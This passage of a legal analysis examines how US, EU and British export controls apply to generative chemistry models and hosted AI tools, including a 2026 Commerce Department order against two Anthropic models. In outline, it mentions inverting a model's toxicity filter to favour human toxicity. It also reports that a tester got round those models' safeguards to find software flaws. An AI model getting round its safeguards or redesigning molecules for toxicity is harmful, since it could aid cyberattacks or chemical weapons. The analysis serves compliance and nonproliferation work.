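The section does not apply where another federal agency already requires a licence. If a customer wanted help designing a nerve agent on the US Munitions List, the State Department's rules on defence services would generally apply instead.

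### Support involving published software

Published software is not subject to the EAR, so section 744.4 does not apply to it. It is less clear whether a US person can breach section 744.6 by helping a weapons programme with a published model.

The wording of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) suggests that their control on US persons' support for chemical weapons covers support given through published information or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules on scope make such support subject to the EAR separately from any item. Section 744.6 expressly excludes published information and software from its controls on semiconductor manufacturing support, but it has no such exclusion for chemical weapons. A court could reasonably infer that the difference is deliberate.

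However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) describes a "longstanding policy" of not applying these restrictions to activities relating to published items or the results of fundamental research. BIS proposed to write the exclusion into section 744.6, but the text in force in August 2026 does not include it. BIS does restrict US persons from supplying foreign-made items to a weapons programme, even if those items are also outside the EAR.

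The restriction therefore appears to apply as written, but BIS has said publicly that it does not enforce it that way. An American who only passes on a published model has a good defence while that policy lasts. BIS could change the policy, which is not part of the regulation.

The exclusion for published items offers less protection to someone who adapts a published model for a weapons programme. The adapted version is unpublished, so exporting it from the United States would fall under section 744.4. Advice on using the original version is a harder case because it literally relates to a published item. Even if BIS chose not to act, American criminal law prohibits knowingly helping anyone develop a chemical weapon, and an export licence would be no defence.

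### Novel compounds and the general purpose criterion

Catch-all controls can cover molecules that no list names because the CWC defines chemical weapons mainly by their purpose. Under the general purpose criterion in Article II, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

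The treaty defines a toxic chemical as one whose chemical action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals. Section 744.4 does not define chemical weapons, but American criminal law uses essentially the treaty's definition, and it would be strange for BIS to use a narrower one.

Section 744.4 covers the design of chemical weapons, so it applies to a program that a weapons laboratory will use to choose its first candidate molecules, even if no compound exists yet when the exporter sends the program.

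Under the general purpose criterion, the same structure can be a weapon design for one recipient and a research sample for another. A protective laboratory such as Spiez might want a set of highly toxic structures to develop detectors, which is a permitted purpose. Inspectors can sometimes infer the purpose of a chemical from its quantity, because a detector laboratory does not need several tonnes. A data file has no comparable quantity, so officials and exporters have to rely more on what they know about the recipient.

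### A vendor receives an order, a request and a warning

Suppose an American software company receives an order for a generative chemistry model from a foreign business that describes itself as a pesticide manufacturer. The model matches no list entry, so it is classified as EAR99. It normally penalises molecules with high predicted toxicity to humans.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, a company can export without a licence unless the regulations require one. The vendor has to check that the destination is not under embargo and that the buyer is not a restricted party. If it finds no red flags, it can deliver the software without a licence. A pesticide manufacturer has an obvious use for a molecule generator, and the vendor does not have to investigate what the customer says about itself. A British or German vendor could also proceed at this stage.

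Three months later, the customer asks the vendor's support team to reverse the toxicity filter so that the model rewards toxicity to humans. Urbina's team made the same change in 2022. The change has legitimate uses, such as generating examples to test a toxicity predictor, but a pesticide manufacturer would normally want compounds that are toxic to insects and safe for people. The request does not fit the customer's business, so it is a red flag that the vendor must ask about before doing the work.

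If the customer gives a credible explanation that the vendor can check, such as a published research project with a university toxicologist, the vendor can make the change without a licence. If the answers are evasive, the vendor should refuse or put the facts to BIS. A vendor that goes ahead anyway risks a finding that it knew about the weapons use. Sending a modified version of the program would then breach section 744.4, and doing the work or talking the customer through the change could breach section 744.6.

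A British vendor with unresolved suspicions would need a licence to send the modified version. An EU vendor that was aware of a weapons purpose would have to notify its authorities and wait for their decision. Article 8 might not cover an EU vendor that only gave advice by telephone, because the generator is unlisted.

The later request does not make the original sale illegal. The vendor did not know of a weapons use at the time, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's separate ban on proceeding with knowledge of a violation applies only if a violation has occurred or is about to occur. But each new update would be a new export, and the vendor would have to judge it on what it now knows.

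Finally, suppose the vendor resolves its concerns, agrees to the change and then gets a telephone call from BIS. If the caller gives formal notice on behalf of the Deputy Assistant Secretary, the vendor immediately needs a licence for the exports the notice covers. It can't wait for the written version or argue that the customer's explanation was convincing. The vendor should also check whether the notice covers its support services, because section 744.6 gives BIS a separate power to require a licence for them.

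If an enforcement agent calls and says only that the customer is under suspicion, the call is not an is-informed notice. It may still make the vendor aware of a high probability of weapons use, especially when combined with the earlier request, and the vendor would then need a licence anyway. The sensible course is to stop and ask BIS.

Neither section requires the vendor to retrieve or disable the customer's existing copy. If the filter is an ordinary setting, the customer can reverse it without making a request that would have alerted the vendor.

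### Case C for wholly unlisted designs

In Case C, a company sends a foreign partner a file of generated structures. The company needs no list-based licence if none of the structures is a listed chemical or belongs to a listed family. The file can still count as technology under the EAR because it contains information for developing the molecules it describes, and unlisted technology is EAR99. Section 744.4 therefore applies if the company knows that the partner will use the file to design a chemical weapon.

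The company needs no licence if the partner is a drug company that wants to know which structures to avoid, or if the company has no information suggesting a weapons use. However, the company has seen the toxicity scores and knows that it is sending a selection of the most toxic results. The scores do not prove that the partner intends harm, but if the partner has no evident reason to want such a selection, the company should treat that as a red flag.

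The company must apply for a licence even if it believes that untested predictions would contribute little to a weapons programme. It can make that argument in its application, and officials will assess whether the contribution is material.

Catch-all controls suit Case C much better than the technology entries do, but the company may know nothing about its partner's plans.

### When the exporter knows nothing

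An automated seller may have only an email address and a payment from each customer. If those details look normal, there is no red flag and the seller has no duty to inquire. With a public download, the developer may have no customer details at all, so even a developer worried about weapons use would have nobody to question.

The rule against self-blinding only partly solves this problem. It prohibits a company from cutting off information it would receive in the normal course of business. A company that deletes its users' project descriptions because they have become alarming would clearly be at risk, but one that has never asked for descriptions is in a better position, even though it knows just as little.

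A company's server may also hold thousands of user requests that no employee has read, including some that an expert would find suspicious. The guidance covers what employees know and what information comes to the company, but not whether an unread log counts as knowledge. If the company's software flags suspicious requests and the company ignores the alerts, BIS could reasonably call that conscious disregard. A vendor that monitors its users may therefore take on duties that a less careful competitor avoids.

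Determined buyers also lie. *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (Brockmann and Héau, 2025) describes how past buyers of materials for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons used front companies, chains of intermediaries and forged end-use certificates. It suggests that governments could record these certificates on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that makes later alterations easy to detect, but acknowledges that this would not stop someone from submitting a false identity. The ledger would also do little to control cheap software that vendors sell without any end-use certificate.

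Governments can tell a whole industry what to look for. In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned in its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that the catch-all controls may apply when an exporter knows that the resulting model will be used for such weapons. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the statement also covers support by US persons.

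Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* argues that the warning may let BIS attribute knowledge to companies that rent out computing power, because they can no longer claim they were unaware of the risk. A similar notice for chemistry software could list warning signs, such as a request to reverse a toxicity score. It would help with vendors that deal directly with customers, but not with anonymous downloads. A general warning should not by itself establish a high probability that a particular customer is developing weapons.

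### Why many governments still prefer catch-alls

Brockmann gives several reasons why AG participants are slow to add emerging technologies to the control lists. A list entry needs technical parameters, and these may still be changing. Governments also want to support scientific cooperation and avoid losing business, and they may assess the risk differently. They must also consider whether buyers can already get the technology elsewhere. Many governments therefore prefer catch-all controls for worrying exports, along with outreach to companies and researchers to explain the risks.

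These reasons apply strongly to generative chemistry models. A list entry broad enough to cover every model that could be used to design toxic molecules would also cover much ordinary drug-discovery software, while a catch-all control leaves most trade in that software unrestricted. Outreach is essential, particularly to small software companies and academic groups that may never have dealt with export controls and might not recognise a suspicious customer.

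Governments also need to share what they learn. Brockmann describes a regular AG meeting, the Information Exchange, where participants discuss particular countries and trends in illicit procurement. This can help officials decide which exporters to warn. Sharing information is especially useful for catch-all refusals, which fall outside the AG's "no undercut" policy. If one government blocks the sale of a generator under its catch-all, a vendor in another participating country can still accept the order unless its own government has heard about the customer.

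## Whether using a hosted chemistry tool from abroad is an export

Most export controls, whether based on a list or on end use, apply only when an item leaves the country or reaches a foreign person. American regulators have long held that using a program from abroad through a web browser is not an export of software. In June 2026 the Commerce Department departed from that view in an order to Anthropic. A bill in Congress would let regulators control remote use directly.

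### The program, the weights and the answer

When a foreign user sends a query to a hosted chemistry tool, the program and the weights normally stay on the provider's server, and only the answer crosses the border. Rozenshtein makes a similar distinction for large general-purpose models, where a government could try to control the weights, the dangerous content in the answers, or any access to the running model. A control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them, but it could stop a developer's foreign employees from working on the model.

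For hosted chemistry tools, the output usually matters more than access to the model, although public debate about hosted AI has mostly concerned access. A general retrosynthesis program and its weights match no control-list entry, so they would rarely need a licence even if the provider sent the user a complete copy. But an unpublished route to a listed precursor can be controlled technology, and it leaves the country whenever the server returns it to a user abroad.

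A user's query can also be an export, from the user's country to the provider's. If a chemist in the United Kingdom pastes a confidential method for making a listed precursor into an American service to improve the yield, the chemist has sent that method abroad and must comply with British export rules.

### Export, release and deemed export

Under the EAR, a person exports an item by shipping or transmitting it out of the United States in any manner, including electronically. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Foreign persons are individuals who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and organisations not incorporated in the United States.

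A release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes on either in speech or writing. As the Harvard Law Review essay notes, the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of code that machines run. A company in Boston can therefore let a foreign employee run a compiled modelling package without a deemed export, but emailing the same package to someone in Brazil would be an ordinary export.

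The classification of weights therefore matters to employers. If weights are technology, an employer may need a licence to show controlled weights to a foreign employee in the United States. If they are software and resemble object code, the deemed-export rule may not apply to them.

BIS further narrowed what counts as a release in its 2016 rule on definitions. It explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology in it, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. A visiting chemist who has the password to a folder of controlled files but never opens the folder has not received the technology in them. The Harvard essay applies the same reasoning to hosted models, whose users see the replies but not the weights, architecture or source code.

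### The advisory opinions on cloud computing

BIS first dealt with remote use in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies that ask how the rules apply to their own facts. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes each one:

- In 2009 BIS concluded that a company renting out computing capacity is not the exporter when a customer uses it to create data and then exports the data.
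- In 2011 it concluded that such a company does not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who have access to customers' controlled data on its network.
- In 2014 it concluded that letting customers use a program in the cloud is not an export of the program, provided they do not download it.

The 2014 opinion addresses the case closest to a hosted chemistry tool. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS's traditional position covers commercial or dual-use software on an American server, provided foreign users cannot download it and do not otherwise receive code, a software licence key or controlled technology.

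Some chemistry services fail one of these conditions because the provider supplies a desktop program that connects to the server, or lets customers download a model they have tuned on the platform. Each download is then an ordinary export of whatever the customer receives. A small connecting program would probably be EAR99 and seldom need a licence, but a downloadable model trained on a precursor manufacturer's confidential records could need one.

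The server's location also matters. An American provider that puts a copy of its model in a German data centre has exported that copy to Germany. The advisory opinions do not change this, because they concern what customers receive.

Latham & Watkins points out that the BIS opinions depend on specific facts and that BIS never intended them to settle every question about cloud computing. The 2009 opinion is the weakest support for a retrosynthesis provider because it concerned a company that supplied computing power, while the customer did the work that produced the data. A retrosynthesis provider also supplies the chemistry, and its model may propose a step the user hadn't considered. Just Security's argument that the company behind a model is the exporter of its answers is therefore more persuasive for such a tool than for rented processors.

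### Encrypted files on foreign servers

The 2016 rule also created an exemption for encrypted files, in section 734.18 of the EAR. Sending or storing controlled technology abroad is not an export if the material is unclassified, the sender protects it with end-to-end encryption of an approved or equally effective standard, and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. End-to-end encryption here means that the file stays unreadable between the sender and the intended recipient, and the cloud company has no key.

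Under a companion provision, the export happens when the sender gives a foreign person the means to read the file. The rules on this "access information" cover passwords and decryption keys, and can cover the file's location. A company could store an encrypted backup of controlled weights on an Irish server without exporting them, but would need to check the licensing rules before emailing the key to a colleague in Dublin.

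The encryption exemption is of little use for a hosted tool, because the foreign user has to read the answer. If the answer contains controlled technology, sending it is still an export, even if it is encrypted in transit. Running a model on a foreign server also differs from storing it there, because the server usually has to decrypt the weights to use them. If the data-centre operator then has access to the key, the encryption is no longer end to end.

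### The European and British definitions

As worded, the EU's dual-use regulation defines export more broadly. The definition covers both transmitting software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU's customs territory and "making available in an electronic form" software or technology to people outside it. The exporter is whoever decides to do either. The 2009 regulation already contained this wording, and Great Britain kept it after leaving the EU.

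EU and American law differ most clearly on files that nobody has opened. If a German company gives an engineer in India access to a folder of controlled reaction data, it has arguably made the data available before the engineer opens any of it. An American company could argue that potential access is not a release. The EU regulation also has no equivalent of section 734.18, so national authorities have to decide how to treat encrypted storage abroad.

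The wording is harder to apply to a program that customers can use but not download. Treating this use as a service rather than an export fits the definition better, because the rest of the definition is about software and technology reaching someone, and these customers receive only answers. But an official could reasonably call it an export, since in ordinary language the provider does make the program available. Guidance from national authorities, such as Germany's BAFA and Britain's Export Control Joint Unit, has mostly dealt with companies that store controlled technical files in the cloud or share them with people abroad. It is less helpful for customers who only run a program, and because each member state does its own licensing, two EU providers could get different answers.

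A general chemistry tool is unlisted, so the list-based controls do not apply to it, whether or not remote use is an export. The question matters for the catch-all in Article 4, which applies only to exports. If remote use is not an export, a provider who knows that a customer is designing a nerve agent may have no duty to notify the authorities. Article 8, on technical assistance, might not apply either, because the tool is unlisted. The authorities would then have to rely on controls on the answers the provider sends, which can be exports of technology, or on the criminal laws that implement the Chemical Weapons Convention.

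Section 744.6 of the EAR already places a clear duty on an American provider in the same position, because it restricts the provider's services whether or not there is an export. The narrower American definition of export therefore leaves a smaller gap than it appears to.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department abandoned the traditional view of remote access, at least for Anthropic. The company received an is-informed letter that day, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown, the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within a country of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

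The concern was about cyberattacks, not chemistry. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes it as a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company had restricted access to because of cybersecurity fears. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, another American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code.

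The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, compared the result to an operable cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow way round the safeguards, which revealed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

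Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including American users, whom the letter had not ordered it to cut off. The company called the order a misunderstanding and said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The letter cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22 of the EAR, under which BIS can require a licence for a specific export if it poses an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

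Neither ground clearly supports such an order. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreign persons from every country. The Harvard essay adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The ECRA provision is not limited to particular countries, but it authorises controls on the export, re-export or transfer of a technology, so the government still had to show that answering a user's prompt is one of these. Mayer Brown considers it new for the department to treat access to a model as an export, and to treat the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as the controlled item.

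The department relaxed the order in stages. A second letter, dated 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. Anthropic confirmed that the government had approved a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In July, S&P Global (2026) described the change more cautiously, as a partial reversal.

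Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to set aside the order and block its enforcement, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's statutory powers. The restrictions ended a week later, leaving little for an injunction to stop, so the government could argue that the case was moot. If the court dismissed the case as moot, it would not decide whether access is an export.

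Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global, he said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that is-informed letters do not need review by other departments, as licence applications do. He also said companies now knew BIS could limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary route in the president's June executive order. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone.

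Kessler's remarks suggest that BIS might use such a letter again. Mayer Brown warns that any provider of dual-use AI services in the cloud could face similar treatment. But it also suggests that BIS may have been reacting to the dangerous output of two particular models, not claiming authority over AI models in general.

BIS would have a stronger legal basis for a letter to a hosted chemistry provider. Section 744.4 of the EAR deals specifically with chemical weapons and applies to every destination, so using it would avoid the mismatch between section 744.22 and a worldwide order, but there would still have to be an export. Section 744.6 would not require one, because it lets BIS require a licence for a US person's services. But BIS would need a reason to think that those services could support weapons work, which is easier to show for one suspicious customer than for every foreign user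 of a retrosynthesis tool.

### Whether access should count as an export

The argument for treating remote access as an export is mostly practical. A customer who can query a model gets much the same benefit as one who owns a copy, without having to buy the computers to run it. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, applied this reasoning to advanced technology generally in the January 2026 debate on remote access, saying that a buyer who cannot purchase a technology should not be able to rent it either (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Remote access is also easier to control than a copy, because the provider can refuse further queries, while a downloaded file is hard to recall.

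The government could make a more technical argument that access amounts to release because a determined user can extract the model's abilities through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. The Harvard essay responds by comparing model access to sharing object code. The EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of effort.

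That answer is convincing for ordinary users, but less so for a customer who sends a retrosynthesis service millions of systematic queries and trains a competing model on the results. That customer may end up with a model close to the original. This would justify treating the extraction as a release, but not treating every foreign chemist's query as one.

The legal arguments mostly favour the traditional view. By definition, a release must reveal technology or source code, and a hosted tool does that only if its answer contains one of them. Companies have relied on the three advisory opinions for years, and Mayer Brown notes that BIS still had them on its website after the June letter. An agency can change its interpretation, but courts usually expect it to acknowledge and explain the change, and a private letter is a poor way to do so.

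The government might also cite sanctions law, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. According to the Harvard essay, this probably doesn't help the government's case, because the sanctions rest on a different statute that covers a wider range of dealings. The comparison suggests that Congress and regulators can name services explicitly when they want to control them.

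Opponents of the letter also argue that if access were already an export, Congress would have little need for a bill giving BIS authority over remote access. This argument has some weight because the bill's sponsors say the same. Latham & Watkins quotes Senator Dave McCormick as saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote use of advanced chips. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the sponsors of a separate bill still said export controls did not adequately cover chips rented through the cloud. But legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about an agency's existing power, and a court would give more weight to the text of the existing statute than to later legislators' views of it.

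BIS itself took a more cautious approach in November 2026, when it addressed foreign companies' rental of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence to send such chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Because the licence requirement applies to the export or transfer of the chips, BIS did not need to declare that using a chip from abroad is an export of the chip. Wiley concludes that the rule significantly narrows the traditional exemption for remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

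An ordinary chemistry service falls far below the rule's threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip capacity. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule could affect a large Chinese drug company that rented a cluster of that size in Europe to train its own generative chemistry model, but it would not affect a chemist asking for a few synthesis routes. The rule also formally removed entry 4E091, the unenforced control on the weights of very large models.

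### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to give BIS express authority over remote use. It defines remote access as a foreign person using a network connection to access an item subject to American export jurisdiction from somewhere other than where the item is physically located. The access must be on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", and the Commerce Secretary must determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

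The House passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which also had a companion bill from a bipartisan group of senators. According to Latham & Watkins, the committee had not acted by March.

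On 17 June, five days after the order to Anthropic, Lawler (2026) proposed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would add the whole text, with the same definition, to the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee normally decides which amendments members may consider, so the proposal was not guaranteed a vote. At the end of June, Mayer Brown still described the legislation as pending. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. The two chambers still had to agree on a common text before any provision could become law.

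The bill covers much more than the advanced chips its sponsors mainly had in mind. Latham & Watkins explains that the phrase about American jurisdiction generally means every item subject to the EAR. That includes EAR99 items, so BIS could regulate foreign access to an unlisted retrosynthesis program on an American server. It could not do so if the program and weights were published. If a provider combined a published model with its own private weights, the private part would probably be covered.

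No chemistry tool would need a licence under the bill until BIS wrote regulations specifying which items, users or uses require one. The Commerce Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk, the proposed method and the economic effects, but would not need their approval. Because the bill requires a finding of serious risk, a rule covering all molecular-modelling services would be difficult to defend, but a rule on hosted generators tuned for toxicity would be much easier.

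One supporter told the House that the definition covered only people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The text in the Congressional Record refers to a "foreign person" without that limit. BIS could limit its rules to a few countries, but a chemistry provider should not assume that the statute would require BIS to do so.

The Senate version better indicates how chemistry tools might be treated because, Latham & Watkins reports, it expressly includes remote access for training AI models that could help someone design, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction. Tuning a generator on a hosted platform to favour nerve agents would fit this description. Asking a finished model for a synthesis route is not training, so BIS would have to rely on the general definition in that case.

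Section 744.6 already restricts American providers who know about a weapons use, so the bill would add less for them. It would make more difference where no US person is involved. Suppose a company in Singapore runs an American retrosynthesis program on its own server for customers in other countries. The program may still be subject to the EAR because of its American origin, and under the bill BIS could require the company to get a licence before letting those customers use it.

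### Case D under each approach

In Case D, a user abroad gets synthesis routes from a hosted retrosynthesis service whose provider knows almost nothing about the user. The table applies to an American provider running an unpublished program on an American server, and to a customer who is not under sanctions.

| Situation | Traditional view | The June letter's view | The bill, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
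| General tool, route to an unlisted molecule | No licence | No licence, unless BIS sends a letter | No licence, unless BIS makes a rule |
| Weights that are listed technology | No licence for use alone | Licence where the list entry requires one | Licence if a BIS rule covers them |
| Provider knows the user is working on chemical weapons | Licence for the service | Licence for the service and the access | Licence for the service; BIS could also cover the access |
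| Unpublished route to a listed precursor, user outside the AG | Licence for the answer | Licence for the answer | Licence for the answer |

Ordinary use of a general tool needs no licence under any of the three approaches. Even if every foreign session were an export of the program, an EAR99 program can go to most customers without a licence. The letter's interpretation would still burden the provider, which would have to know where its users were, and possibly their nationality, to check for embargoed destinations and restricted parties. An email address and a payment card may not reveal a user's location or nationality.

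The letter's view matters most for a model whose weights are listed, such as one trained on a precursor manufacturer's plant records. The traditional view lets the provider open the model to foreign customers and consider only the answers, whereas the letter's view would require a licence before a customer outside the AG could ask even about a harmless solvent. The traditional view is the better reading of the current regulations, so a provider can generally rely on it for the program and weights unless BIS tells it otherwise.

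If a hosted chemistry tool sends a user outside the Australia Group an unpublished method for making a listed precursor, the transmission is probably an export of controlled technology. The provider could cite the 2009 advisory opinion and argue that the user is the exporter, but the provider's model produced the method and its server sent it. Not having read the query would be a weak defence, because the list-based requirement applies whether or not the provider knew what it was sending. If the method is for a listed nerve agent, the provider may instead be sending technical data under the munitions rules, and would need to ask the State Department.

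Much the same is true of the answers a European provider's tool returns, since sending controlled technology to a user outside the EU is clearly an export. Whether letting that user run the program is also an export depends on what "making available" means, and the provider would have to ask its national authority.

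## How new software gets onto the control lists

The dispute over hosted tools would matter far more if a control list named molecule-design software. No list does now, but governments revise their lists most years. Since 2020 the United States has added entries for gene-synthesis software, AI software that analyses satellite and aerial images, and the weights of very large AI models. It has also listed some laboratory machines partly because they produce data for training AI. These precedents are the best available guide to whether a chemistry model could be added.

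### The Australia Group's procedure

Technical experts from the participating governments regularly review the Australia Group (AG) lists. If they think a new item should be controlled, they study it and take a proposal to a meeting of participants, who can accept it provisionally. Final adoption requires consensus. The Federal Register (2021) describes a "silence procedure" in which the AG sets a deadline after the meeting and adopts the measure unless any participant objects by then.

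The Australia Group has published four factors that participants consider before listing an item:

- whether anyone has used, made, transferred or sought it for chemical or biological weapons
- whether it has significant potential for such use
- whether controlling it would hinder weapons programmes, or could reasonably be expected to
- whether governments could apply and enforce the control at a reasonable economic and administrative cost

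The factors expressly apply to software as well as to chemicals, pathogens and equipment. The AG describes them as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, so an item can be listed without satisfying all four. In 2023, for example, participants agreed to control neosaxitoxin, a nerve poison closely related to a toxin they already controlled. The Federal Register attributes the decision to the poison's high toxicity and resistance to heat, not to any past use as a weapon. A program could likewise be listed for its potential, even if no one had used it to make a weapon. Experts can measure neosaxitoxin's toxicity in a laboratory, but a design program's danger is harder to assess because it depends largely on what the user asks for.

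The AG can also alert industry to a product without adding it to the controls. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) includes a short list of items that experts propose for awareness-raising guidelines to industry, including fermenters smaller than the 20-litre control limit and agricultural drones with a payload of 20 litres or less. The guidelines do not create a licence requirement, but they help exporters identify unlisted products that might be sought for a weapons programme. The AG could include chemistry software in such guidelines without first agreeing on a precise technical definition. That would mainly help companies recognise a suspicious order under the catch-all controls.

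### Section 1758 in the United States

The United States has its own procedure for new technologies, under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which is section 4817 in the US Code. The procedure covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already covered by existing controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2020) describes how several government departments identify candidates together, using public and classified information. The departments must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

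The public must have a chance to comment during this process, even though most rules issued under ECRA are exempt from the usual duty to consult. Once the departments have identified a technology, the Commerce Secretary must establish appropriate controls, which at a minimum require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The Secretary of State must also propose the technology to the relevant multilateral group, which for chemical weapons is the AG. Section 1758 also allows interim controls, and the Commerce Department cited this power in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

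Section 1758 refers only to "technologies", and export law usually distinguishes technology from software. One commenter on the gene-synthesis proposal argued that BIS therefore had no power under the section to control programs. BIS replied, according to the Federal Register, that the word also covers goods and software in a related statute on foreign investment. Under this reading, a chemistry program can be an emerging technology whether officials classify the program as software or classify its weights as technology.

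The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly used section 1758 together with the multilateral groups. According to its *Commerce Identifies Emerging Technology, Expands Controls on Exports of Software* (2021), BIS had controlled 37 technologies in four rules since 2018, before it added gene-synthesis software. All but one had gone through the multilateral process.

### The temporary category and geospatial software

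BIS can also act quickly and unilaterally through a temporary category called the 0Y521 series, which it created in 2012. A letter for the type of item replaces the Y, so software is 0D521 and technology is 0E521. The series is for items that no other entry covers but that BIS, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, thinks it should control, either because they provide a significant military or intelligence advantage or for foreign policy reasons. Preventing chemical weapons would clearly count as a foreign policy reason.

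An item normally stays in the series for one year. BIS can extend this twice, by one year each time, if the United States has proposed the control to a multilateral group. For any further extension, the head of BIS must find that it serves national security or foreign policy. If BIS neither extends the classification nor moves the item to a permanent entry, the item returns to EAR99.

In January 2020 BIS used the series for AI software that analyses geospatial imagery. Entry 0D521 covers programs specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model often used to recognise images, for this purpose. The software must do four things to fall under the entry:

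- give the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle
- adjust the examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation
- train the network on them
- use the trained network to find similar objects in other images

The entry required a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS renewed it in January 2021 and again a year later.

A program that performs only three of the four functions falls outside the entry. This makes the entry clear but easy to design around, since a developer could replace the graphical interface with typed commands. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the American controls on AI software at the time as narrow and aimed at niche systems. 0D521 is a good example, and also the best precedent for controlling a program that does not belong to any listed machine.

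Chemists could describe a generative model in the same way, as a generator, a toxicity predictor and a feedback loop connecting them. But ordinary drug-discovery software has all of these parts, so an entry would have to specify whether the scoring rewards or penalizes toxicity, which a user may be able to change after delivery.

### National lists in the European Union

An EU member state can also control items without waiting for the AG. Article 9 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation lets it require a licence for items that are not on the common EU list, or prohibit their export, for reasons of public security (including preventing terrorism) or human rights. The state must promptly notify the European Commission and the other member states, and the Commission publishes the national lists together. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 to control exports of some advanced chipmaking equipment.

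Article 10 gives a national list some effect in the rest of the EU. Suppose the Netherlands listed generative models tuned to favour toxicity in humans. A Dutch company would need a licence to send such a model outside the EU. A German company with a similar model would need a licence only if the German authorities told it that the export might be intended for uses of concern to public security or human rights. The German authorities could rely on the Dutch list without adopting their own.

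This route lets one government act without persuading 26 others, but if the German authorities have not heard about the order, the German company can export a model that its Dutch competitor cannot. National lists are therefore more useful for items that only a few identifiable companies make, which describes Dutch chipmaking equipment much better than chemistry software.

### The gene-synthesis precedent

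The closest precedent for chemistry software comes from biology. Nucleic acid synthesizers build strands of DNA or RNA from a sequence stored on a computer, and assemblers join shorter strands into longer ones. The AG's biological equipment list covers these machines if they are at least partly automated and designed to make continuous strands longer than 0.5 kilobases (500 units of genetic code).

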